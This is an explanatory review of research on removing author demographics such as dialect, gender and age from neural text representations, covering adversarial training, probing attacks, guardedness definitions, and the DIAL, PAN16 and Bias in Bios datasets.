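# Removing author demographics from text representations: what leaks, what is lost, and what it says about understanding language

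## What does a text representation reveal about its author, and how is that measured?

In natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, a *representation* is a vector, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, that a model computes from a text before making a prediction. Spam filters, sentiment trackers and programs that sort job applications commonly use such vectors. People of different ages, genders and backgrounds write differently, and a vector computed for another purpose often retains enough of these differences to reveal such traits of the author.

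What a text representation reveals about its author matters mainly when a decision about that person rests on what they have written. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) gives the examples of credit ratings, insurance rates and hiring, where gender, race or age should play no part. Such an attribute is called a *protected attribute*, and what the system has to predict is its *main task*. Researchers have since developed several methods for *concept erasure*, which means changing representations so that nobody can predict a chosen attribute from them, while preserving the rest of their content. Some methods train the model against a second network that tries to predict the attribute, and others use projection to remove from the vectors the directions that encode it. Whether any of them can succeed without making a system worse at understanding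 language depends first on what the vectors contain and how that is measured.

### From text to vector

The *encoder* is the part of a model that produces the representation. Elazar and Goldberg trained a small one that assigns each word in a tweet a vector of 300 numbers, random at first. An LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, then processes the tweet word by word, updating a state that is also 300 numbers long. The state after the last word is the representation, written h(x) for a text x. A second, smaller network c takes only h(x) as input and outputs the prediction, so the whole system is f(x) = c(h(x)). Training makes small adjustments to both the encoder and c to reduce errors on the main task.

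Because c uses only h(x), its prediction cannot depend on anything that h(x) lacks. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point using information theory, stating that a model's output can hold no more information about an attribute than its inputs or hidden states do. If the vectors carry no information about gender, neither do the decisions. But c may ignore gender information that the vectors do carry, so finding an attribute in them is evidence only of a risk of discrimination.

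Training also does nothing to remove surplus information, because it rewards correct answers on the main task and doesn't penalize whatever else the 300 numbers encode. DeepMoji, an encoder that became a standard test case, shows how much surplus information a representation can hold. In *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations for detecting sentiment*, Felbo, Mislove and colleagues (2017) gathered 1,246 million English tweets containing any of 64 common emojis, removed the emojis, and trained a network to guess which one had been there. Word vectors pass through two LSTM layers that run over the text in both directions. An attention layer then gives each position t a weight aₜ, and the representation is the weighted sum v = Σ aₜhₜ, where hₜ is the network's vector for the word at that position. A word such as "amazing" can therefore count for more than "the".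 The largest version picked the right emoji 17.0% of the time, against 1.6% for random guessing.

After training a network to guess emojis, Felbo and colleagues froze the trained layers, added a new final layer, and trained that layer alone on eight benchmarks for sentiment, emotion and sarcasm. The resulting model beat the systems they took as the state of the art on all eight, scoring 92% against 86% on a set of YouTube comments. The vectors learned for guessing emojis also held information about sarcasm. Researchers call this transfer learning, and it is why they reuse encoders. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg argued that it also makes demographic leakage unsurprising, because a vector that is useful for tasks its makers never planned is useful for unwelcome ones too.

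### Why leaving out the label is not enough

DeepMoji learned to predict emojis without being given a demographic label, yet its representations still picked up the demographic attribute from the words. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) tested a stricter precaution, deleting each subject's first name, the gendered pronouns, and the titles *mr*, *mrs* and *ms* from a large collection of online biographies. It then trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, using 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations so that occupation alone could not predict gender. A model that registers only which words occur was right 65.5% of the time and a recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% by chance.

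The network put most weight on *women*, *husband*, *mother*, *woman* and *female*. Deleting those words too would still leave clues to gender, because so many others correlate with it that De-Arteaga and colleagues judged removing them all infeasible. They compare this to orchestra auditions, where a curtain hides the candidates but the sound of their shoes can still reveal their gender. Since these classifiers were trained to predict gender, their accuracy measures how much information about gender is available in the text. How much of that information an encoder keeps when it is trained for another purpose has to be measured separately.

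### Attacking the vectors

The usual procedure, which Elazar and Goldberg set out in this form, runs as follows.

1. Train the encoder and its classifier on the main task, and record the main-task accuracy.
2. Freeze the encoder, run all the texts through it and store the vectors.
3. Train a fresh classifier, the *attacker*, to predict the protected attribute from the stored vectors. It has no access to the texts or to the encoder.
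4. Test the attacker on vectors it did not train on, and subtract chance level from its accuracy. The difference is the *leakage*.
5. Apply a removal method, train a new attacker, and compare both the leakage and the main-task accuracy with the earlier figures.

Many papers call the attacker a probe. *Chance level* is the accuracy of always guessing the largest group, without using the vector. With two equally large groups, it is 50%. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses a set of tweets of which 63% belong to one group, so chance level is 63%. An attacker that scores 65% on these tweets shows a leakage of only 2 points, while the same score on balanced data would show a leakage of 15 points.

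If the attribute is correlated with the main task, an attacker can predict the attribute by detecting only the task label. In one of Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women wrote 80% of the negative ones. An attacker that detected only sentiment would then guess gender correctly 80% of the time, even if the vector held no other information about gender. Elazar and Goldberg therefore trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, where sentiment does not help predict gender. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) call what the task label alone reveals about the attribute *imputation*, and what the vector adds among items with the same task label *conditional leakage*. They also showed that vectors can seem free of the attribute in an overall comparison with chance and still leak it within each label. Their experiments used face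 photographs and chest X-rays, but the argument does not depend on the kind of data.

A successful attack proves that the attribute is present, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it is absent. Akbari and colleagues processed vectors to remove an attribute, and neural-network attackers then scored at chance. A support vector machine, a different type of classifier, reached around 80% on the same vectors. The neural networks did about as well after the researchers compressed the vectors into fewer dimensions, so the information had been present throughout and the first attackers had been hard to train. Akbari and colleagues now run ten attackers on each set of vectors and report the best score, which is sensible, although an attacker they haven't tried might still do better.

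### Two degrees of protection

Elazar and Goldberg call an attribute "guarded" when nobody can train a classifier to predict it from the vectors better than chance. Later work distinguishes types of guardedness by which kinds of classifier cannot predict the attribute.

*Linear guardedness* concerns predictors that multiply each number in the vector by a fixed weight and add up the results. Belrose and colleagues define it as the state in which no such predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, a family that includes the error measures in everyday use. They proved that this holds exactly when all groups have the same average vector. For two groups, z = 0 and z = 1, the condition is

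E[h | z = 1] = E[h | z = 0].

One half of the proof is that, with a convex loss, a constant does at least as well as any linear predictor when all groups have the same average vector. A linear predictor's average output for a group depends only on the group's average vector, so its average output is then the same for every group. Because the loss is convex, replacing the individual outputs with that average never raises the expected loss.

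The condition is useful because it is easy to check and enforce, but it only constrains group averages, so other differences can still reveal the attribute. Suppose the vector is a single number, which is 0 for every member of one group and either −1 or +1, equally often, for members of a second group of the same size. Both averages are 0, so the attribute is linearly guarded, and a logistic regression fitted to these data will predict the same probability for everyone. Yet checking whether the number is 0 identifies everyone's group correctly. Even a linear threshold at 0.5, set by hand rather than fitted by minimizing a convex loss, classifies three quarters of them correctly.

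*Nonlinear guardedness* rules this out. It means that no classifier of any kind can predict the attribute from the vector, because the two are statistically independent. The whole distribution of vectors, not only its average, is the same in every group. Failed attacks are consistent with nonlinear guardedness, but no number of them can prove it.

### The data and their labels

Three collections of text recur throughout this research, and none of their labels is quite what its name suggests.

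DIAL goes back to *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016), which used 59.2 million geotagged tweets sent by 2.8 million US users in 2013. The paper matched each tweet to its census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the ethnic composition of these areas over each user's tweets. It calls this average "a rough proxy" for the likely demographics of author and neighbourhood. For each tweet, a statistical model then starts from the author's census figures and adjusts them to the tweet's wording, so a tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can still be classified as something other than African-American English (AAE).

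The method finds the dialect. Blodgett and colleagues checked its output against features that linguists had already documented. The habitual *be* of "I be tripping bruh", for example, was about twelve times as frequent in the tweets aligned with African-American demographics as in those aligned with white ones, and the gap was far larger for spellings such as *iont* for "I don't". But Elazar and Goldberg, who kept only tweets that the model had classified with over 80% confidence, used AAE as a stand-in for Black authors and Standard American English (SAE) for white ones. Most later papers use the word "race". As Blodgett and colleagues note, not all African-Americans speak AAE and not all its speakers are African-American. The label also comes partly from the words themselves, so a classifier that predicts it from words is bound to have some success. DIAL can show whether an encoder keeps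 or loses a dialect, but not that a vector reveals the race of a Black author who writes in SAE.

The second collection, PAN16, comes from a public competition in guessing authors' traits. Rangel, Rosso and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*. Annotators looked for LinkedIn profiles that linked to a personal Twitter account. They took age from the date of birth or, more often, from the year the person began a degree, and they took gender from the name and photograph. They dropped unclear cases. The collection includes up to 1,000 tweets per user. Elazar and Goldberg report 436 users (the competition's table lists 428 for English) and merge the five age bands into two, 18–34 and 35 or over.

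These labels at least describe the author, but they are coarse. Someone who went to university at thirty will count as younger than they are, and gender here means what an annotator saw in a picture. The small number of people is a bigger worry. Elazar and Goldberg drew 170,000 tweets from the dataset, nearly 400 per user, and if one person's tweets appear in both the training and test sets, an attacker can score better by recognising individuals. The cues also may not generalise well beyond tweets. When 17 teams in the competition trained on the tweets and tested on other social media posts, the best of them identified the gender of English-language authors 55.75% of the time, against 54.02% for a random baseline.

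The last dataset is Bias in Bios, from which De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the pronouns. They searched a public archive of web pages for passages that begin with a name, "is a" and a job title, and obtained 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The main task is to predict the occupation from the text after the first sentence. The gender label comes from the pronouns in these third-person biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not be sure that the subjects had written them, so the label gives the gender of the person described. That suits a study of automated recruiting, where the harm falls on the candidate regardless of who wrote the text. But the label is weak evidence about authorship, and results based on it reflect how people write about women and men more than how women and men write.

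### Leakage before any removal

Elazar and Goldberg first measured what encoders leak without any attempt to prevent it. They balanced the training data so that each combination of task label and attribute was equally common, which made the chance level 50% throughout. The two main tasks were to predict a tweet's sentiment, with positive and negative emojis as labels, and to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user after the mention itself was deleted. For comparison, they also trained models to predict each attribute directly.

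| Data and main task | Main-task accuracy | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy | Accuracy when trained directly on the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL, sentiment | 67.4% | "race" (dialect) | 64.5% | 83.9% |
| DIAL, mention | 81.2% | "race" (dialect) | 71.5% | 83.9% |
| PAN16, mention | 77.5% | gender | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| PAN16, mention | 74.7% | age | 59.4% | 64.8% |

Dialect was no help in predicting sentiment, but the sentiment encoder still kept a good part of it. An attacker could predict dialect from the encoder's vectors at 14.5 points above chance, compared with 33.9 points for a model trained directly to predict it. The design had removed correlations between task and attribute, so the leak probably occurs because words and constructions that help with sentiment or mentions also differ between groups. When Elazar and Goldberg reintroduced a correlation, the attacker's accuracy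 for dialect on the sentiment vectors rose to 73.5%, while its accuracy for age hardly changed, from 59.4% to 59.7%. Even 60% accuracy on a single tweet could matter, because a system that holds hundreds of tweets by one person can combine its guesses.

DeepMoji leaked more. Attackers identified "race" from its vectors with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age with 67.1%. For race and age, they did slightly better than models trained specifically to predict those attributes, presumably because DeepMoji was trained on over a billion tweets and those models on fewer than 170,000. DeepMoji's training data were also used as Twitter supplied them, and some emojis are much more popular with some groups than with others.

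These 2018 results came from small recurrent networks and now matter mainly as the baseline for the removal experiments that followed. Newer encoders leak at least as much. Before removal, Akbari and colleagues measured an accuracy of 99.4% for gender on Bias in Bios, with both Google's BERT and a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, and about 80% for "race" on DIAL's mention data with BERT. Pronouns probably account for most of the gender accuracy, which is far above the 68.2% from biographies without them.

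### What accuracy does not register

The other half of the measurement is the *task loss*, the drop in main-task accuracy after removal. It differs from a *comprehension loss*, which is a decline in the ability to interpret text correctly, and either can occur without the other.

A drop in task accuracy can be harmless, as Elazar and Goldberg's data show. Their sentiment classifier reached 67.4% accuracy when dialect and sentiment were unrelated, and 79.5% in an unbalanced sample where the two were correlated, because dialect had become a shortcut to the label. Removing dialect from the second encoder should therefore lower its accuracy by up to twelve points without making it any worse at understanding tweets.

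The opposite case is harder to detect. In AAE, "he be late" means that he is regularly late, while "he late" means that he is late now. An encoder that no longer separates AAE from SAE may no longer separate these two sentences either, and a two-way sentiment score would barely change, since both are complaints. This is *entanglement*, where the features that carry the attribute also carry information needed for other purposes. The sentiment labels are also a crude measure. Elazar and Goldberg examined their classifier's errors and found many ambiguous tweets, such as "You make me so angry, yet you make me so happy".

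Low leakage does not guarantee fairness. In an appendix, Elazar and Goldberg argue that on balanced data a guarded classifier satisfies three common definitions of fairness. Their proof works for demographic parity, which requires that both groups receive each prediction equally often. It does not work for equality of odds or equality of opportunity, which compare the groups among items with the same true label. For example, a sentiment classifier could always be right about tweets in SAE and guess at random for tweets in AAE. If its single output is the entire representation, half of each group is labeled positive, so no attacker can do better than 50%. The attribute is then guarded in the strongest sense, even though the output carries no information about the sentiment of AAE tweets.

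## Does adversarial training remove the attribute, and what does the task lose?

Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the *adversary*, which learns to predict the protected attribute from the representation. At the same time, the encoder learns to produce representations from which the adversary cannot predict it. Two papers applied this method to author demographics in 2018. One reported that it hid age, gender and location without reducing accuracy, while the other warned against relying on it. Their conclusions differed largely because they tested the result in different ways.

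### How the training works

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the standard technique for adversarial training to help an image classifier trained on one kind of picture, such as computer-generated images, work on another kind, such as photographs, that had no labels. The technique learns features that do not reveal which collection an image comes from. It becomes a method of concept erasure when the features are instead trained not to reveal the author's demographic group.

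The method adds an adversary a to the encoder h and the task classifier c. Like c, the adversary takes only h(x) as its input. For a text x with task label y and protected attribute z, training has two goals:

- The adversary minimizes L(a(h(x)), z).
- The encoder and the task classifier minimize L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(a(h(x)), z).

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when a classifier gives the correct answer a high probability. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the adversary does worse. The weight λ sets how much this counts relative to errors on the main task. The adversary has no effect on the encoder when λ = 0. If λ is very large, the encoder can most easily lower its loss by giving every text the same vector, which prevents any adversary from recovering the attribute but is useless for the main task.

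Ordinary training software minimizes a single loss, so it cannot directly handle two opposing goals. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a *gradient-reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. One training step runs as follows.

1. The encoder computes h(x). The layer passes it on unchanged, and both classifiers make their predictions.
2. The software works backwards from each loss to compute its gradient, which gives the direction in which every parameter would have to move to increase that loss. It moves the parameters of c and a the opposite way, so that both classifiers improve.
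3. Before the adversary's gradient reaches the encoder, the layer multiplies it by −λ. The encoder's parameters θ therefore change according to θ ← θ − μ(∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_z/∂θ), where μ is the step size and L_y and L_z are the losses on the task and the attribute.

The encoder thus learns representations that improve predictions of the task label and worsen predictions of the attribute. After training, the developer discards the adversary and keeps the encoder and the task classifier, so the system needs no demographic labels when in use.

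### Why an adversary at chance proves little

The adversary's accuracy during training is an unreliable measure of how much of the attribute remains. Ganin and Lempitsky note that the loss of such a classifier measures how different two groups of vectors are only if its parameters are optimal for telling them apart. The adversary's parameters are rarely optimal during training, because the encoder changes at every step and the adversary must be updated to match.

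An encoder can make the adversary fail without removing the attribute. Suppose one number in the vector is +1 for group A and −1 for group B, and the adversary has learned that a positive number means A. The reversed gradient lowers the number for A and raises it for B. If the encoder overshoots, the signs swap. The adversary then misclassifies everyone, but a new attacker trained on the same vectors would classify everyone correctly. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, had this problem with one of the losses they tried, which penalized the encoder whenever the adversary gave the correct group a high probability. With only two groups, the encoder learned to make the adversary choose the wrong one, and the attribute remained recoverable.

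The formal reason appears in Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*. The mutual information between representation and attribute, which measures in bits how much one reveals about the other, is

I(h; z) = H(z) − H(z | h).

H(z) is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the vector, which is 1 bit for two equally large groups. H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and it equals the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve. A real adversary may do worse than the best possible predictor, so subtracting its loss from H(z) gives only a lower bound on the vector's information about the attribute. An adversary that answers "50%" for every text has a loss of 1 bit, so the bound is 0 whether the vector reveals nothing about the attribute or reveals it completely. Moyer and colleagues suggest training the adversary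 for longer between encoder updates, which brings it closer to the best possible predictor but still gives no upper bound.

### A success judged by the adversary alone

*Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations* (Li, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018) found that adversarial training improved accuracy on its first task, part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on). After training the tagger on a larger collection of web text, the researchers used 600 sentences from the review site TrustPilot, with the sex and age of each author. Adding adversaries for sex and age raised accuracy from 90.9% to 92.2% on sentences by women and from 91.1% to 92.1% on those by men. For authors under 35 it rose from 89.9% to 92.0%, which narrowed the gap to authors over 45 from 1.5 points to 0.3.

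The gain was larger on lyrics, subtitles and tweets in African-American Vernacular English, which Li and colleagues had kept out of training. Average accuracy there rose from 71.7% to 77.0%. Tagging requires some grasp of sentence structure, so this result is evidence that adversarial training doesn't have to damage a model's reading of text. But it is weak evidence that the training removed demographic information, because the researchers did not report how much information about sex or age remained in the tagger's vectors. They suspect the adversaries acted as a regularizer, a constraint that stops a model from memorizing its training data. A regularizer could well help a tagger trained on so few sentences, whether or not it removed any demographic information.

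They did report on removal for their second task, predicting the star rating of a review. They took 10,000 English-language reviews from each of five countries and trained a convolutional network, which detects short sequences of words, against adversaries that predicted the reviewer's age, sex and location.

| | No adversarial training | Adversaries for all three attributes | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
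| Rating, F1 score | 40.1 | 40.2 | – |
| Location, adversary's accuracy | 53.4% | 28.1% | 20.0% |
| Sex, adversary's accuracy | 66.9% | 62.5% | 62.3% |
| Age, adversary's accuracy | 65.3% | 61.8% | 57.8% |

With an adversary for location alone, accuracy on that attribute fell further, to 22.1%. Li and colleagues called it surprising that so much personal information could disappear without affecting the ratings. However, the attackers were the same classifiers that had trained alongside the encoder, tested on new reviews. The weight λ was also only 0.001, so the encoder received a thousandth of the adversary's gradient. The encoder may have discarded most of the information about location, or it may have shifted just enough that the adversary's rule stopped working. Telling these apart would have required a newly trained attacker.

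### What a fresh attacker recovered

Elazar and Goldberg pointed out this gap in Li and colleagues' evaluation and addressed it in their own. They added an adversary, with λ = 1, to the small tweet classifiers whose leakage they had already measured. The adversary and the attacker had the same architecture, with one hidden layer of 300 units.

On the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy in predicting dialect soon dropped to about 50%, which is chance, and stayed there. It was 49.0% after 50 passes through the training data. But a new attacker, trained on the finished vectors of the same tweets, reached 56.0%, so the vectors still contained some information about dialect. The only difference between the two classifiers was that the attacker learned from vectors that no longer changed.

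The same thing happened in all four combinations of task and attribute. The data were balanced, so chance is 50% for every accuracy in the following table. Two of the columns express gains and losses as shares of the accuracy above chance, to make them comparable. For example, sentiment accuracy fell from 17.4 points above chance to 14.7, a loss of 16%.

| Main task and attribute | Task accuracy | Share of task signal lost | Attacker's accuracy | Share of leakage removed |
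|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dialect ("race") | 67.4% → 64.7% | 16% | 64.5% → 56.0% | 59% |
| Mention, dialect ("race") | 81.2% → 81.5% | none | 71.5% → 63.1% | 39% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% → 75.6% | 7% | 60.1% → 58.5% | 16% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% → 72.5% | 9% | 59.4% → 57.3% | 22% |

Removing dialect from the sentiment classifier seems to have lowered task accuracy by the most points, but it also removed the most leakage. For gender, the method lost 7% of the task signal and left 84% of the leakage in place. For the mention task, it removed more than a third of the dialect leakage with no measurable loss in accuracy. It is therefore hard to find a fixed ratio in these results between leakage removed and task performance lost. Losing the attribute as a shortcut doesn't explain the drops in accuracy, because the data were balanced. Either the training procedure damaged the encoder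 or the features that carry the attribute were also useful for the task, and it isn't possible to tell which from these accuracies.

The smaller differences are somewhat uncertain. With 10,000 test tweets, each accuracy has a margin of about ±1 point from chance variation, and a second training run would produce a somewhat different encoder. The 1.6-point fall for gender is not far outside that margin.

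Elazar and Goldberg also checked whether adversarial training had fully removed the attribute from the vectors of the training tweets and only failed to generalize to others. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. Accuracies ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, so the attribute remained even in the vectors of tweets the adversary had trained on. On another 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, the attacker for dialect reached 59.7%, so the figure of 56.0% had understated the leak.

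### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by using up to 8,000 hidden units, values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and ensembles of adversaries that started from different random parameters. Each of these reduced leakage in some cases, but none did so reliably.

For dialect on the sentiment task, none of the larger adversaries did better than the original one with 300 units. For gender, the largest of these did best, cutting leakage to 5.4 points. For age, 500 units gave 4.3 points, while 5,000 units gave 10.2, which is worse than the 9.4 points with no adversary. This erratic pattern suggests that luck in training mattered about as much as size. It also means that picking the best result from many settings will tend to make the method look better than it is.

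Raising λ had a clearer limit. At λ = 3, the sentiment classifier leaked dialect by 10.2 points, more than the 6.0 points at λ = 1, even though the adversary's accuracy was almost exactly at chance. At λ = 5, the sentiment classifier learned nothing and stayed at 50% accuracy. In the age experiment, the mention classifier still learned its task at λ = 5. Leakage fell by two thirds, to 3.2 points, but accuracy fell to 69.0%, a loss of 23% of the task signal. The best trade-off was for gender at λ = 1.5, which halved the leakage to 4.9 points with the same task accuracy as at λ = 1.

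The ensembles gave the most consistent improvement. With five adversaries, leakage fell to 4.8 points for dialect, 4.1 for gender and 5.7 for age. This removed 67%, 59% and 39% of the original leakage, but also 21%, 12% and 19% of the task signal. Accuracy on the main task stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten adversaries the main task could not be trained at all. Combining the remedies brought no further improvement.

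The adversaries in an ensemble may all learn the same cues. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) added a penalty that pushes their hidden layers to be orthogonal, so that each adversary has to detect the attribute in a different way. With this penalty, training was more stable and the model treated the two dialect groups more equally, but the paper's results on skewed data show that leakage remained a problem.

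### When the attribute is a clue to the answer

Real data are seldom balanced. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment on skewed data, in which each sentiment class was split 80/20 between the dialects. One adversary reduced leakage from 23.5 to 10.6 points above chance and task accuracy from 79.5% to 76.8%. It therefore removed 55% of the leakage and 9% of the task accuracy above chance. Larger adversaries left more leakage, between 13.8 and 19.4 points. Using five adversaries reduced leakage to 8.6 points, but task accuracy fell to 71.5%.

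Losing a shortcut should lower a model's accuracy somewhat, but only on test data where the shortcut works. Han and colleagues skewed their training tweets in the same proportions but tested on balanced ones, where relying on dialect leads to errors. Adversarial training raised sentiment accuracy from 71.6% to 74.3%, averaged over ten runs. It also cut the gap between the two groups in how often the model recognised positive tweets, from 31.8 points to 13.0. With three diverse adversaries, accuracy was 74.5% and the gap was 8.4 points.

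Adversarial training produced these improvements while removing almost no dialect information from the representation. Han and colleagues froze DeepMoji, an encoder trained to predict emojis, and trained two layers on top of it. A linear attacker on the last hidden layer identified dialect with 85.6% accuracy before adversarial training and 84.3% afterwards. The accuracy of an attacker given only the model's final output fell from 70.1% to 61.5%. The final classifier evidently relied less on dialect, although its input vector still contained that information. Such a model makes fairer decisions but offers almost no privacy to an author whose vectors someone else can read. Han and colleagues conclude that the adversarial loss must also adjust the pretrained encoder to make the hidden vectors unbiased.

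### The tweets that still leaked

An average accuracy of 56% could mean that every tweet's vector leaks a little or that a few leak a lot. To find out, Elazar and Goldberg trained the sentiment encoder ten times with different random starts and attacked each version separately. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of these, or 82%. The leak is therefore quite uneven. Most authors had some protection, but for a minority of tweets the attackers identified the dialect in nearly every run.

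Some of these tweets contain spellings such as *Naw* and *Bestfrand*, or constructions such as "Going over Bae house", which has no possessive *'s*. The SAE examples include tweets about homework, Spain and wanting to be tan again. The clues to the author here are mostly what people were doing or wishing for, rather than grammar or spelling. An encoder that dropped these clues would also lose part of the tweet's content.

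The researchers suspected that rare words were part of the cause, because they appear too seldom for an encoder to adjust their vectors. They compared the words in tweets that attackers consistently classified with the words in tweets on which attackers split evenly, excluding words found in both. The words in the first set were rarer, and the difference was highly significant. Rare dialect spellings also make it hardest to remove dialect while preserving meaning. An encoder that hides the dialect of *Naw* but still represents the refusal has to give it the same vector as *No*, and it can learn that equivalence only from enough examples.

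Most of the leak came from how the recurrent network combines words, rather than from the word vectors. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by combining the word vectors of one encoder with the recurrent network of another. The attacker scored 59.3% with word vectors from an unprotected encoder and a network trained against five adversaries, and 67.8% with the reverse combination. The network also represents the meaning of a sentence in how it combines words.

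### Does the leak exist outside the sample?

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, question part of the 2018 result. They argue that an attacker uses any correlation it finds, including those that exist only in the dataset at hand. A phrase like "as a mother" indicates gender almost everywhere, but the word *bling* may go with one age group in reviews of accessories and with another in film reviews. Other correlations are accidents of a finite sample.

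They repeated the experiments on age and gender with the PAN16 tweets and set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. They then applied the attackers to other collections without retraining them. The table gives the attackers' accuracy for encoders trained without and with an adversary. Chance is 50%.

| Texts on which the attacker was tested | Age, without | Age, with | Gender, without | Gender, with |
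|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16 tweets by other authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| New tweets by 100 authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Tweets from the company Crowdflower | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Outside PAN16, nearly all the figures are close to 50%, even for encoders trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leak consists of correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new texts. They also showed 28 volunteers the tweets whose authors' gender the attackers had identified most confidently. The volunteers' ratings did not differ significantly between tweets by men and tweets by women, so the cues the attackers used were not obvious to human readers.

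This objection is serious, but it does not apply to everything in the 2018 paper. The attackers also worked on other people in PAN16, which shows that they had learned to do more than recognise individuals. That figure still needs caution, because at nearly 400 tweets per user, 10,000 tweets represent only about 25 people. A few unusual authors could shift the result by several points, and a significance test that treats every tweet as independent would not show this.

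For age, Barrett and colleagues had no new tweets. Their near-chance age figures come from blogs, reviews and other social media, and even the teams that built systems for the PAN16 competition had found it very hard to predict traits across kinds of text. The two new Twitter collections provide better evidence on gender, and they support the objection.

An attacker's rule can fail on vectors that still contain demographic information. Barrett and colleagues tested whether a rule learned on PAN16 tweets still works on blogs and reviews. They did not train new attackers on the blog or review vectors, and such attackers might have found other traces of age and gender. The appropriate test depends on the harm. A hiring system applies a fixed classifier to new applicants, so it matters whether the correlations it learned persist. Someone who obtains stored vectors and some matching demographic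 labels can train a new attacker on those vectors, and can use even a correlation peculiar to that sample.

Barrett and colleagues did not retest "race", for which Elazar and Goldberg had their strongest result, 59.7% on unseen tweets. Those tweets came from the same collection, DIAL, so they were a weaker test than a new data source. But DIAL has millions of users, so an attacker is much less able to succeed by recognising individuals. And since its labels partly reflect wording, dialect features should predict them in any sample labelled the same way. The leak of dialect is therefore probably real, while the leaks of age and gender from the 2018 encoders may not extend beyond PAN16. On the data where the attackers worked, they still worked after adversarial training, and Barrett and colleagues describe their findings as "orthogonal" to the earlier paper's main point, that such training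 does not always remove an attribute.

### How later work measures leakage

A leakage figure thus depends on the vectors, the sample of authors and the attacker. Later studies have improved mainly on the attacker. Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, train five new attackers on each encoder, report the best of them, and average over five complete runs. They use balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for each group, so that always guessing the largest group scores no better than chance. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues add *minimum description length*. They train an attacker on 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, and so on up to all of it, and add up the bits needed to transmit the labels using its predictions at each stage. If the attribute is hard to extract, the attacker needs more examples and the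 total is higher. Two encoders can have the same final accuracy and still differ on this measure.

Both studies replaced the small recurrent network with BERT, a much larger pretrained encoder, and adjusted all of its weights during training. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also trained the encoder to bring the adversary's prediction as close as possible to an even split instead of making it wrong, which removes the encoder's incentive to swap the groups. The chance level in the following table is 50%, except for age in the study by Hauzenberger and colleagues, where it is 20% because they keep five age groups.

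| Study | Main task and attribute | Task accuracy | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Sentiment, dialect ("race") | 76.4% → 72.9% | 81.2% → 58.2% |
| Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Mention, gender | 89.7% → 89.8% | 68.5% → 50.8% |
| Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Mention, age | 89.3% → 89.2% | 60.1% → 54.7% |
| Hauzenberger and colleagues | Mention, gender | 93.5% → 93.7% | 70.4% → 52.3% |
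| Hauzenberger and colleagues | Mention, age | 93.5% → 92.9% | 53.6% → 31.4% |
| Hauzenberger and colleagues | Occupation, gender | 84.1% → 84.2% | 67.2% → 56.9% |

BERT initially leaks more than the older encoder, but adversarial training also removes more from it. For gender on the mention task, nearly all the leakage disappears and the task loses nothing. The losses of about two points that Elazar and Goldberg found on this task were therefore probably due to their encoder or training procedure, rather than to the task needing the author's gender. When the task was sentiment and the attribute was dialect, BERT lost 3.5 points, or 13% of its task signal, close to the 16% that the small network had lost. The data were balanced in both cases, so there was no shortcut to lose. These two experiments are the best sign in this group of results that sentiment and dialect are entangled, though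 they cannot prove that reading sentiment depends on dialect.

The PAN16 figures are still open to the objection about samples. When Hauzenberger and colleagues trained against gender alone, the attacker's accuracy for age also fell, from 53.6% to 34.8%, almost as far as when they targeted age. They attribute this to a correlation between the two attributes. But their attackers may have partly been recognising the few hundred authors in the collection, since identifying a tweet's author reveals both traits. Training against either attribute would then suppress the same personal cues. The researchers warn that removal based on one dataset may fail on texts from another domain.

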